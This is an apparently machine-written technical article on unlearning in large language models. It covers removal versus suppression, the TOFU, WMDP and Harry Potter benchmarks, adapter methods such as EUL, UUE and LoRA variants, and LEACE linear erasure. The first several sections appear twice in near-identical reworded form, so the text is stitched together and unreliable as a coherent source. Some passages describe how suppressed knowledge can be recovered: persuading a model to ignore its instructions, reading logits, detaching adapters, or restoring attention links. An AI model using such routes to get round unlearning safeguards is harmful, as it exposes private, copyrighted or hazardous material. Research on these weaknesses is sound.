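# Making Language Models Forget by Changing the Architecture or the Inputs and Outputs

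## What it means for a language model to forget

Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model lose, or stop showing, chosen information without retraining it from scratch. Interest in it began with privacy law, particularly the European right to have personal data erased. Copyright disputes and worries about dangerous knowledge came later. Unlearning is unusually hard in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because nobody can locate where a given fact is stored in one.

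### Why there is no entry to delete

A language model takes in text and gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) a score, called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, the system picks a token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The model computes the logits through a long chain of arithmetic on its weights, which are numbers. Llama 2 7B, a Meta model used in many unlearning experiments, has about seven billion weights.

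Training sets a model's weights by repeatedly adjusting them to predict text better. The training program feeds the model a passage and computes the loss, which is the sum of −log p over the tokens that came next, where p is the probability the model gave to each one. The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After trillions of tokens, the weights are the accumulated result of an enormous number of these shifts. The model can then reproduce some passages word for word from the weights alone. These passages count as memorised content, but no group of weights stores such a passage and nothing else.

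An administrator can delete one row of a database without affecting the others because each row has an address. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, contrast this with language models, where nobody has a clean way to find one training example in the weights and remove it. Facts are even harder to remove than passages. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, gives the example of the statement that Biden is the US president, which appears in the news articles, books and casual messages a model is trained on. If the effect of one of these texts is undone, the others still support the fact. It is also unclear where the fact ends, and Liu asks whether forgetting Joe Biden should include forgetting the colour of his cat. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, count this unclear boundary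 among the main obstacles to unlearning in language models.

### The retrained model as the standard

Removing a text from the training data and training a new model certainly ends the text's influence on the weights. But Llama 2 7B, a small model by current standards, took more than 184,000 hours of processor time to train, according to *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023). Few developers could retrain a model for each removal request, but the field still uses the model that retraining would produce as the standard for judging other methods.

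The training data D consists of the forget set F, whose effect on the model should disappear, and the retain set R, which is everything else. The retrained model is a model trained from scratch on R alone. In practice, the forget set is often a stand-in for the actual training data to be forgotten. Someone who wants a model to forget a novel may not know which copies, reviews and fan pages the model was trained on, so they assemble texts that represent the subject.

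Exact unlearning means that the unlearning procedure produces the same models as retraining would. Training involves chance (the order of the examples, for one), so two runs on identical data end with different weights, and the comparison has to be between probability distributions over possible models. Write A for the training procedure and U for the unlearning procedure. In the notation of Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models*, slightly simplified, unlearning is exact if

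Dist( U(A(D), F), A(R) ) = 0,

where Dist is a distance between the two distributions. Retraining meets the condition trivially. So, for practical purposes, do schemes that divide the data among separately trained parts and retrain only the part that saw the deleted text. Of such schemes Liu writes that "the algorithm is the proof": no one needs to test whether the text left a trace, because nothing still in use ever saw it.

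Approximate unlearning relaxes the condition by allowing a distance of up to some threshold t. A stricter version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much one record can affect a result. It requires the probability of getting any particular model by unlearning, divided by the probability of getting it by retraining, to be between e^−ε and e^ε. If ε is 0.1, this ratio must be between about 0.90 and 1.11. Almost nobody has proved such a guarantee for a large language model, and in most papers "approximate" means only that the researchers hope to imitate the retrained model and have run some tests. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues also list a "weak" guarantee, which covers the logits but not the weights.

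Using a retrained model as the standard has its own problems. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, point out that full retraining is generally infeasible for models this large and that outside auditors cannot access proprietary data. They therefore adopt a looser goal, that the model should no longer memorise the forget set but should keep everything else. Even with unlimited money, it would be hard to know in advance what the retrained model should say. If it were retrained without the fact that Biden is a politician and then asked who he is, it might answer vaguely, give a confident wrong answer or admit that it does not know. A method can score well or badly depending on which of these the tester expects.

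An auditor cannot verify exact unlearning by inspecting the finished weights, because two different datasets can produce the same model. Liu's simplest example is a straight line fitted to points that already lie on it. Removing one point leaves the line unchanged. Proof of exact unlearning therefore has to come from a record of how the developer trained the model.

### Removal and suppression

The discussion so far concerns how training data affects the weights, but much of the work on language models aims instead to stop certain text from appearing. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which ends the influence of chosen training data on the weights, from suppression, which makes chosen content less likely to appear in outputs, regardless of what the weights contain. Their central argument is that achieving one does not achieve the other.

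It is easy to suppress a model's knowledge without removing it. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) prints replies from a Llama 2 chat model behind a guardrail, meaning a prompt or filter placed around the model. Given the start of a sentence about Hagrid's love of magical creatures, the model replies that it doesn't think it has ever heard of that before. The paper counts this as a correct case of unlearning, which it is if judged by the output alone. But the weights are unchanged, and without the guardrail the model still completes sentences about Hogwarts.

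Completely removing data also doesn't guarantee that a model will never output it. Suppose a developer deletes every record containing a certain phone number and retrains the model. This is complete removal by definition, but the new model has learned the format of phone numbers from other examples and may still generate the deleted one. That output wouldn't depend on the deleted records, but the person could still get unwanted calls. Retraining probably makes the number less likely to appear, but can't rule out that it will.

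Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman to show why it is hard to decide how much training data to delete. Removing the copyrighted pictures still leaves photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. If the developer also removes comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form, the model may well lose the ability to draw Spiderman, along with a great deal that nobody wanted it to lose. There is no rule for where to stop between these extremes.

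I have found no good reply in the literature to the phone-number half of the argument. A better algorithm would not answer it, because it applies even to perfect retraining.

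## What it means for a language model to forget

Machine unlearning aims to remove chosen information from a trained model, or stop the model from showing it, without retraining the model from scratch. Interest in it began with privacy law, particularly the European right to have personal data erased. Copyright disputes and worries about dangerous knowledge came later. Unlearning is unusually hard in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because nobody can pinpoint where a given fact is stored in them.

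### Why there is no entry to delete

A language model takes in text and gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) a score, called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, the system picks a token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The model computes the logits through a long series of arithmetic operations that use its weights, which are numbers. Llama 2 7B, the Meta model used in many unlearning experiments, has about seven billion weights.

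Training sets the weights. The training program feeds the model a passage and computes the loss by adding up −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The program then shifts each weight by a tiny amount in whichever direction lowers the loss. Over trillions of tokens, an enormous number of these shifts accumulate. The trained model can reproduce some passages word for word from its weights alone. These passages count as memorised content, but no group of weights holds such a passage and nothing else.

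Nobody has a clean way to find one training example in a language model's weights and remove it, whereas an administrator can delete a database row by its address without affecting other rows. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) starts from this contrast. Facts are even harder to remove than passages because the same fact can appear in many texts. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) gives the example that Biden is the US president, which a model's training data will include in news articles, books and casual messages. Undoing the effect of one of these texts would leave the others supporting the fact. It is also unclear where the fact ends, and Liu asks whether forgetting Joe Biden should include forgetting the colour of Biden's cat. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) counts this missing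 boundary among the main obstacles to unlearning in language models.

### The retrained model as the standard

Removing a text from the training data and training a new model is certain to end the text's influence on the weights, but it takes a great deal of computation. Llama 2 7B, a small model, took more than 184,000 hours of processor time to train, according to *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023). Few developers could retrain a model for each request, but researchers use the model that retraining would produce as the standard for judging other methods.

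The forget set F is the part of the training data D whose effect on the model should disappear, and the retain set R is the rest of D. The retrained model is trained from scratch on R alone. In practice, the forget set is often a stand-in for the actual training texts. For example, someone who wants a model to forget a novel may not know which copies, reviews and fan pages were in its training data, so they assemble texts that represent the subject.

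Exact unlearning means that the unlearning procedure produces the same models as retraining would. Training involves chance (the order of the examples, for one), so two runs on identical data end with different weights, and the comparison has to be between probability distributions over possible models. Write A for the training procedure and U for the unlearning procedure. In a simplified version of the notation that Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues (2024) use in their survey *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models*, unlearning is exact if

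Dist( U(A(D), F), A(R) ) = 0,

where Dist is a distance between the two distributions. Retraining meets the condition trivially. So, for practical purposes, do schemes that divide the data among separately trained parts and retrain only the part that saw the deleted text. Of such schemes Liu writes that "the algorithm is the proof": no one needs to test whether the text left a trace, because nothing still in use ever saw it.

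Approximate unlearning relaxes the condition to a distance of at most some threshold t. A stricter version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much one record can affect a result. It requires that the probability of getting any particular model by unlearning, divided by the probability of getting it by retraining, lie between e^−ε and e^ε. If ε is 0.1, the ratio must be between about 0.90 and 1.11. Most methods for language models have no such proof, and in many papers "approximate" means only that the researchers tried to imitate the retrained model and ran some tests. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues also list a "weak" guarantee, which covers the logits but not the weights.

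The retraining standard is hard to apply. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that full retraining is generally infeasible at this scale and that outside auditors cannot access proprietary data. The survey therefore uses a looser goal, that the model should no longer memorise the forget set but should keep everything else. Even if retraining were affordable, it would be hard to know in advance what the retrained model should output. For example, a model retrained without the fact that Biden is a politician might respond to a question about who he is with a vague answer, a confident wrong one or an admission that it doesn't know. A method's score can depend on which of these the tester expects.

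An auditor also cannot verify exact unlearning by inspecting the finished weights, because two different datasets can produce the same model. Liu's simplest example is a straight line fitted to points that already lie on it, where removing one point doesn't change the line. The proof therefore has to come from a record of how the developer trained the model.

### Removal and suppression

The discussion so far concerns how training data affected the weights, but much of the work on language models aims instead to stop certain text from appearing. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which ends the influence of chosen training data on the weights, from suppression, which makes chosen content less likely to appear in outputs, whatever the weights contain. They argue that neither one achieves the other.

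It is easy to suppress a model's knowledge without removing it. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) prints replies from a Llama 2 chat model behind a guardrail, meaning a prompt or filter placed around an unchanged model. Given the start of a sentence about Hagrid's love of magical creatures, the model answers that it doesn't think it has ever heard of that before. The paper classifies this reply as correct unlearning, which is accurate judging by the output alone. But the weights haven't changed, and without the guardrail the model still completes sentences about Hogwarts.

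A model may still produce information that was removed from its training data. Suppose a developer deletes every record containing a certain phone number and retrains the model. This is complete removal by definition, but the new model has learned how phone numbers are structured from many others, so it may still generate the same digits. The owner's number would then be exposed, even though the output didn't come from the deleted records. Retraining perhaps makes the number less likely to appear, but it can't rule it out.

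No rule determines how much training data a developer should delete to make a model forget something. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman to show what happens as the developer deletes more. Removing the copyrighted pictures leaves photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. If the developer also removes comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form, the model may well lose the ability to draw Spiderman, along with a great deal that nobody wanted to lose.

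The phone-number half of the argument is hard to get around, and a better algorithm would not help, since the argument applies even to perfect retraining. The other half is a matter of degree. Bogen and colleagues accept that suppression may be enough for some purposes, such as when only odd and hostile use of the system would expose the content. Liu goes further and doubts that fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) is fundamentally different from a prompt that tells the model to pretend, since neither comes with proof. Liu guesses that fine-tuning steers a model better and is harder to undo, but calls the point "very much up for debate".

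*SoK*, a survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), sorts methods by whether their designers intend removal or suppression, then discusses recent findings that many of the removal methods may work as suppression in practice. It formally defines unlearning by outputs alone, requiring the unlearned model's output probabilities to be as close as possible to the retrained model's. Adding an instruction to the prompt can count as unlearning under this definition, but never under one based on the model's weights.

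### Three levels of access

How much suppression is worth depends on what the person on the other side can reach.

A user with only chat access can type prompts and read replies. The user can rephrase a question, supply hints or try to persuade the model to ignore its instructions, but every attempt passes through any guardrail the operator has added.

A user who also receives logits can see how the model ranks the tokens it did not choose, and may find a suppressed answer ranked just below the top one. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an "illusion of forgetting" in which a model starts to give wrong answers while the right answer keeps the same probability as before.

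Detachable safeguards don't protect a model from someone with full access to its weights, such as anyone who downloads an openly released model. That person can run the model without its filters, remove an added layer, inspect the numbers passing between layers, or train the model further.

A company that builds a product on another firm's model through a paid interface usually cannot change the model's weights, so it has to do the unlearning by changing the inputs and outputs.

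### Where a method acts

In their survey, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues sort unlearning methods into four kinds by where in the model each acts, and rate the guarantee each method offers.

| Kind | What changes | Example | Rated guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global weight modification | Potentially every weight | Raising the loss on the forget set | 1 exact, 7 approximate |
| Local weight modification | A chosen subset of weights or neurons | Switching off neurons tied to private data | 5 approximate |
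| Architecture modification | New parts join the model, usually with the original weights frozen | An extra layer trained for one forgetting request | 3 weak, 2 "weak/no" |
| Input/output modification | The text going in or coming out | Examples in the prompt that counteract a training example | 4 weak |

The following sections cover the nine methods of the last two kinds. Seven are rated "weak" and two are rated lower, because a method that leaves the original weights unchanged can guarantee at most a change in the logits.

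The ratings are judgements, however, and those in the upper rows look generous. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues define approximate unlearning by a bound on the distance to the retrained model, yet they acknowledge that most of the literature proves no such bound. Methods rated "approximate" in the table have therefore seldom been shown to meet the definition. The two "weak/no" ratings may be too harsh. Those methods confine some of the training data to added layers and retrain those layers on request. The survey criticizes them because text from the original pretraining stays in the model permanently, but the retraining does remove data that was used only in the added layers.

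Most methods that change the weights start from gradient ascent, which reverses training by adjusting the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. This also penalises ordinary language, which makes up most of the tokens in any text. Eldan and Russinovich give the example of "Hello. My name is Harry", where penalising the last word teaches the model to unlearn the meaning of "my name is". Many variants therefore add a term that keeps the loss low on the retain set. Eldan and Russinovich instead fine-tuned the model on neutral answers. They replaced the distinctive terms in the Harry Potter books with generic ones ("Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy"), recorded the model's predictions for the altered text, and, after some correction, trained it to make the same predictions for the original.

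### What the benchmarks measure

Three test cases come up again and again.

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors invented by GPT-4. Maini and colleagues fine-tune a model on all of them, then apply an unlearning method meant to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors and remember the rest.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Researchers test a model on these questions before and after unlearning and treat a lower score as a sign that the model no longer shows the knowledge.

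In Who's Harry Potter, Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a Llama 2 chat model forget the Harry Potter novels. They measured forgetting with 300 prompts meant to elicit details from the books, and used standard language benchmarks to check that the model still worked.

The Harry Potter results show why the level of access matters. On the 300 prompts, a familiarity score that gives most weight to names and details unique to the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007. At the level of logits, Eldan and Russinovich used 30 prompts and summed the probabilities of telltale next tokens, which fell from 0.244 to 0.006. They left the third level to others by publishing the weights and inviting people to attack the model. They had found some leaks themselves, as the model still listed Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools, and they warned that their prompts might miss cleverer ways of extracting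 the material. Maini and colleagues cite later work that found information about Harry Potter still in the model, and according to the subtitle of one reply, *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), removing Harry Potter "is harder than reported".

Nobody could check that model against a retrained one, because nobody had trained a Llama 2 without Harry Potter. TOFU avoids this problem by using invented authors who appear nowhere else, so fine-tuning the same base model on the retain set alone gives a true retrained model with little compute. That is a large part of its appeal, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. But TOFU is less realistic, since facts learned through brief fine-tuning on tidy question-and-answer pairs may not be stored in a model the way facts from pretraining are.

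TOFU's main score, forget quality, asks whether a statistical test can tell the unlearned model from the retrained one. It begins with a truth ratio for each question in the forget set:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers ÷ probability of the right answer, reworded

Each probability is adjusted for the length of the answer. For a question about an invented novelist's genre, the reworded right answer is historical fiction and one of the wrong answers is romance. The rewording matters because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence used in training. The ratio tends to be low if the model has learned the fact. A model that was never trained on the fact has no particular basis for giving the right answer a higher probability.

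Computing the ratio for every question gives one list of numbers for the unlearned model and another for the retrained model. For each list, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test plots a curve of the share of numbers below each value, then finds the widest gap between the two curves. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least that wide if both lists came from the same distribution. Unlearning aims for a high p-value, which means that the test does not detect a difference between the models. Before any unlearning, with 20 authors in the forget set, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

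A second score, model utility, measures how well the model still performs on what it should not forget. Maini and colleagues calculate it as the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the retained authors, real authors and general facts, so that a single measurement near zero lowers the whole score sharply.

None of the four weight-changing methods tested did well. With two authors to forget, no method reached a p-value of 0.05. With more authors, some did, but the models' utility collapsed, and one model's answer about an author's future plans ended in "running running running". In one run, scores dropped more on data closer to the forget set. They fell sharply on the retained authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on general facts.

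A high forget quality means that the test failed to tell two models apart, which doesn't show that they are alike. The two-author task has only 40 questions, so a high p-value is easier to reach there than on the larger sets. The test also compares only answer probabilities. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 out of a maximum of 1.0 on the two-author task, but its method subtracts a second model's logits from the original model's and leaves the original weights, which still contain information about all 200 authors, unchanged.

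## Adapters added to a frozen model

An adapter is a small trainable module that a developer adds to a model whose original weights are frozen, so they no longer change. Developers first used adapters to teach models new tasks, because training a fraction of a per cent of the weights takes much less memory than training all of them. For unlearning, the developer trains the adapter so that the combined model's outputs no longer reveal the forget set. In the basic design, the adapter runs on every input, and the memorised content stays in the frozen weights. Some systems instead run the adapter only when a detector flags the input, and others put the data that may need to be deleted in the adapter itself.

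### Training a layer against a frozen teacher

*Unlearn What You Want to Forget* (Chen and Yang, 2023) proposed this design under the name EUL. Chen and Yang used T5, a Google language model built from a stack of transformer blocks, like nearly all current language models. Each block holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. An attention layer mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. EUL inserts unlearning layers after the feed-forward networks. Chen and Yang trained only these layers, about 0.5% of the parameters.

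The frozen original acts as a teacher and the model with the added layers as a student. Write F(x) for the teacher's output probabilities on a text x and F′(x) for the student's. The main part of the loss is

L_KL = α Σ_retain KL(F(x) ‖ F′(x)) − Σ_forget KL(F(x) ‖ F′(x)).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. Lowering this loss therefore keeps the student close to the teacher on the retain set and pushes it away on the forget set.

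Because of the minus sign, the loss rewards the student for disagreeing with the teacher rather than for being ignorant. Suppose the teacher gives a film review a 90% chance of being positive. A student that answers 50% has a divergence of about 0.37, while a student that answers 10% has a divergence of about 1.76. The second student therefore gets the lower loss, even though it is confidently wrong and the first just doesn't know.

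Two more terms complete the loss:

L = L_KL + λ L_task + γ L_LM.

L_task is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. L_LM penalises the student for correctly filling in masked words on the forget set, which reverses T5's original training. Chen and Yang set α to 0.8, λ to 1.0 and γ to 0.2, and alternated between one pass over the retain set and one over the forget set. Most of the forgetting came from L_KL. Removing it raised accuracy on the forget set from 65.7% to 90.8% in the test described next.

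### Forgetting more than a retrained model

For that test, Chen and Yang fine-tuned T5-base on 20,000 film reviews from the website IMDB to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They then simulated deletion requests by choosing reviews that mention particular people or films. Forgetting 0.5% of the data, or about 100 reviews, gave these results:

| Model | Accuracy on new reviews | On retained reviews | On forgotten reviews | Updating time |
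|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.2% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Retrained | 92.8% | 100% | 92.5% | 6,685 seconds |
| EUL | 93.0% | 100% | 65.7% | 1,200 seconds |

EUL took less than a fifth of the time that retraining took and did no visible harm elsewhere. But the retrained model classifies forgotten reviews about as well as new ones, because it has seen neither and has learned from other reviews how to recognize praise. EUL's accuracy on the forgotten reviews is 65.7%, much closer to the 50% expected from guessing, so it lowers accuracy on them more than retraining does.

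Chen and Yang treat lower accuracy on the forget set as better. Formally, they want the new model's outputs on the forget set to share no information with the original model's. A retrained model would not meet this goal, since it still agrees with the original on more than nine in ten of the forgotten reviews.

The EUL model misclassifies 34.3% of the forgotten reviews, about five times its 7.0% error rate on new reviews. Someone with a set of candidate reviews could use this difference to guess which ones someone had asked to have forgotten. This is an inference from the accuracy figures, and Chen and Yang did not run such an attack.

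Chen and Yang ran a related check after forgetting 1% of the data. They trained a classifier to separate forgotten from retained reviews using the vectors in the model's final layer. It was right 56.6% of the time for EUL, 54.2% for the original model and 55.0% for the retrained one. This is mildly reassuring, but the classifier barely learned anything in any of the three cases, and the check did not cover the model's mistakes. Chen and Yang leave open whether unlearning might make forgotten data identifiable.

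The overshoot depends on the task. On SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, the word overlap between the model's and the reference summaries fell from 70.2 to 38.4 on the forgotten conversations, fairly close to the retrained model's 42.4. Overshooting is sometimes desirable. When Chen and Yang flipped the labels on 10% of the IMDB reviews and then made the model forget them, EUL reached 93.0% on new reviews, slightly above the retrained model's 92.5%.

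### Fusing layers from successive requests

Deletion requests arrive one at a time. Chen and Yang train a separate unlearning layer for each request and then combine the layers with a formula, which needs no further training. For request i, let X_i be the matrix whose rows are the vectors that enter the layer when the model reads the forgotten text, and let W_i be the weights trained for that request. The fused weights W should give nearly the same outputs on each forgotten text as the layer trained for it, so they minimise

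Σ_i ‖X_i W − X_i W_i‖².

This is a linear regression, and its solution is

W = (Σ_i X_iᵀX_i)⁻¹ Σ_i X_iᵀX_i W_i.

In one dimension, the fused weight is a weighted average. Suppose two requests have inner products X_iᵀX_i of 4 and 1, and their layers have weights of 0.5 and 1.0. The fused weight is (4 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.0) / (4 + 1) = 0.6. This matches neither layer's weight and is further from that of the request with the smaller inner product. With many dimensions, one matrix can reproduce both layers exactly if the vectors from the two requests point in unrelated directions. The fused layer differs from the original layers only where those directions overlap.

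The formula uses the matrices X_iᵀX_i but not the text, so the operator can delete the text after training but still keeps the matrices computed from it. The formula has no term for the retain set, so only testing can show whether a fused layer preserves retained knowledge.

Chen and Yang print full results for only one sequence of three requests. In that sequence, the fused layer had 92.4% accuracy on new reviews, compared with 91.0% for a single layer trained on the requests in turn. On the forgotten reviews, the fused layer had 60.8% accuracy and the single layer 64.2%. Both were already well below the retrained model's 90.0%, so fusion increased the overshoot. The paper labels the 60.8% and 64.2% figures as retained-set accuracy, but they match its results for forgotten reviews.

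### Null-space adapters

EUL protects retained knowledge by penalising changes to it during training. UUE, a later method introduced in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), instead restricts which changes the adapter can make. Its adapter sits after the feed-forward network in some of the middle blocks and multiplies each vector h by a matrix U. U starts as the identity matrix, so inserting the adapter changes nothing. Unlearning adds an update E to U, which shifts the output by Eh.

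The aim is to make Eh almost zero for every h that comes from retained text. If all retained vectors had a zero in their third coordinate, an update that read only the third coordinate could never affect them. Directions like this make up the null space of the retained data. Real vectors are never so tidy, so Wang and colleagues look for directions that retained text hardly uses. They collect the retained vectors as the columns of a matrix H_R and compute the eigenvectors of H_R H_Rᵀ. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of the retained vectors along one direction. The method keeps the directions whose eigenvalue is below a threshold γ and forces E to read only from them. It follows that

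‖E H_R‖ ≤ √γ ‖E‖.

With γ at 0.01, the setting that worked best in the paper's tests, the combined change to all the sampled retained vectors is at most a tenth of the size of the update. The bound doesn't cover knowledge outside the sample. The restriction can also prevent forgetting, because no permitted update can change the vectors to be forgotten if they have no component in the permitted directions.

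For the forgetting itself, the method finds a small nudge to each forgotten vector h that would make the original answer more likely. Call the nudged vector a. The update then tries to move the adapter's output to −a, the opposite point. With the forgotten vectors in H_F, their targets' opposites in A_F, and N for the projection onto the permitted directions, the best update is

E = −(H_F + A_F) H_Fᵀ N (H_F H_Fᵀ N + λI)⁻¹,

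where λ penalises large updates. In one dimension, with h = 1, a = 1.2, λ = 1 and no restriction from N, E is −2.2/2 = −1.1. The output moves from 1 to −0.1, part of the way to −1.2. Wang and colleagues also test a cheaper version with a smaller, factorised update.

On TOFU, with two of the invented authors to forget, UUE raised the forget quality of Phi-1.5B, a small Microsoft model, from 0.003 to 0.054. The best of the eight established methods in the comparison reached 0.014. With ten authors to forget, UUE still scored highest, but its forget quality was only 0.0000003, far from matching the retrained model. On the two-author task, a measure of textual overlap with the forgotten answers was 0.32 for UUE on Phi-1.5B and 0.44 for the retrained model, so the UUE model had forgotten too much. On Llama 2 7B the overlap was 0.46 against 0.40, so it had forgotten too little. Some of the replies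 are also garbled. Asked where one author was born, the model answered "I can't reliably the birthplace".

On WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, UUE cut the average accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, from 54.5% to 35.4%, where guessing would give 25%. But accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, also fell, from 60.8% to 48.7%. The null-space restriction evidently didn't protect all of the model's general knowledge, perhaps because the sample of retained text, partly drawn from Wikipedia, covered too little of what MMLU tests. UUE did better on a larger model, Yi-34B, where biology accuracy fell from 75.3% to 45.2% and MMLU accuracy fell by less than two points.

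### Low-rank adapters

Most other recent adapter methods use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves a weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W₀ + BA. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Together they have less than 1% as many entries as W₀.

Training only a small adapter also seems to preserve more of the model's other knowledge. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) used LoRA to make a version of Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter books, then repeated the procedure while training all the weights. The score for retained knowledge was 0.658 with LoRA and 0.306 with full training. The method alternates between repairing damage on the retain set and taking a small forgetting step. The forgetting step makes the model less certain about each next token and stops once its probabilities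 are spread widely enough, which avoids EUL's open-ended reward for disagreement.

However, a limit on the loss doesn't stop the overshoot. After BLADE made a small Llama model forget two TOFU authors, the model assigned the right answers an average probability of 0.002, compared with 0.166 for the retrained model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues combine forgetting and utility in one score that rises as this probability falls. BLADE gets 0.808 and the retrained model gets 0.655. Because the score puts BLADE well above the retrained model, which is the standard of comparison, it is measuring suppression and will favour whichever method suppresses most.

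Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, apply the geometric idea behind null-space adapters to LoRA. They start the adapter in directions that are used heavily for forgotten text and little for retained text, then penalise any overlap during training between the columns of B and the main directions of the retained vectors. On Zephyr-7B this lowered average WMDP accuracy to 35.1%, almost the same as UUE, while the model kept at least 95% of its MMLU score, compared with about 80% for UUE. Wang and colleagues didn't test this method, and the two papers may not use the same MMLU questions, but on these figures the earlier method's softer restriction looks at least as good as UUE's strict one. The LoRA method's results on TOFU were erratic. Its best forget quality on Llama 2 7B, converted from logarithms, was about 0.2 for two authors, 0.000004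 for ten and 0.08 for twenty.

*Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest forget quality among these methods, 0.93 for forgetting twenty authors on Llama 3.1 8B. That score is hard to interpret. In the same comparison, RMU, a well-known method that scrambles a model's internal vectors on forgotten text, scores 0.88, but Wang and colleagues measured RMU at about 10⁻¹³ on Llama 2 7B with only ten authors to forget. Different models and settings may explain part of the gap, but comparing forget quality across papers is not a reliable way to rank adapters.

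Chen and colleagues' more informative experiment tested what remains in the model after unlearning. Just before a model produces a sensitive word, some attention layers draw information from particular earlier tokens. The LoRA adapters change the attention layers by learning to weaken those links, which lowered average WMDP accuracy from 58.6% to 27.7%, close to guessing. The researchers then restored the original model's contributions along those links, leaving the rest of the unlearned model unchanged. Accuracy rose to 47.2%, recovering about 63% of the loss. Restoring an equal number of random links gave only 28.8%. So the adapters had blocked access to the knowledge, and most of it was still available once the links were restored.

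Other methods train an adapter so that the model gives different answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LUNE*, fine-tune LoRA adapters only on statements that contradict the target fact, such as "The capital of France is not Paris" or a claim that the capital is Lyon. Raising the probability of these answers lowers that of the true one. The method needs no retain set, so it suits developers who no longer have the training data. On a benchmark of real-world facts, the model stopped giving the target answer to 88.5% of the prompts, and to 79.4% when the researchers reworded them. Training on vague or loosely related examples lowered the first figure to 65.3%. The approach has a drawback for privacy, because a denial that names the right answer reveals it, and a model retrained without the fact would not have learned to deny it.

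### Linear erasure

An added transformation can also come from a proven formula. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues count both linear transformations and extra learnable layers as architecture modifications. The best-known example of such a transformation is *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure. It targets a labelled property, such as whether a text is about a man or a woman, rather than a particular document.

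LEACE multiplies each internal vector by a matrix and adds a constant so that the resulting vectors have zero covariance with the concept. It uses the transformation that does this while changing the vectors least. For a yes-or-no concept, zero covariance means that examples with and without the concept have the same average vector, and LEACE needs to remove at most one direction (after rescaling) to achieve this. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a common steering method, removing a concept's direction from a model's internal vectors, is a special case of LEACE for vectors with zero mean and unit covariance.

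Erasure guarantees that no linear classifier can use the erased vectors to predict the concept with a lower expected loss than a classifier that ignores them. This holds for every convex loss, including the log loss used in training, because a linear classifier's average score is now the same for both groups, and replacing varying scores with their average never increases the expected value of a convex loss.

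*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even when two groups have equal averages after erasure, a linear score may still rank members of one above the other. Suppose group A has the value −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 otherwise, while group B always has 0. Both averages are 0, but a random member of B ranks above a random member of A two times in three, and the non-linear rule "is the value exactly 0?" separates the groups perfectly. Only full statistical independence would rule out both kinds of leak, and LEACE doesn't provide it. In a language model, the blocks after the erased layer are non-linear, so they may pick up traces that a linear classifier would miss.

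### Detaching and merging

All the adapters above except LEACE are trained or fitted with few proofs about forgetting. Detaching any of the adapters restores the original computation exactly, because the original weights never changed. This helps an operator who finds that unlearning broke something, or who wants to start afresh when a new request arrives, but it also means that anyone who can remove the adapter can recover the forgotten material.

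An operator can remove the switch by merging. With LoRA, this means computing W₀ + BA once and storing the result as the new weight matrix. A small case shows the effect:

- W₀ has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4).
- B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (0.1, −0.2), so BA has the rows (0.1, −0.2) and (0.2, −0.4).
- The merged matrix has the rows (1.1, 1.8) and (3.2, 3.6).

The feed-forward network ends in a matrix multiplication, so the operator can merge UUE's adapter too, by multiplying that matrix by U. This generally does not work for an adapter with a non-linear step.

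After merging, someone who receives only the new weights has no module to detach and cannot directly recover W₀. Llama and many other models are public, though, so that person can often download the original instead. The operator also loses the easy rollback unless they keep a copy of W₀, which still contains the memorised content.

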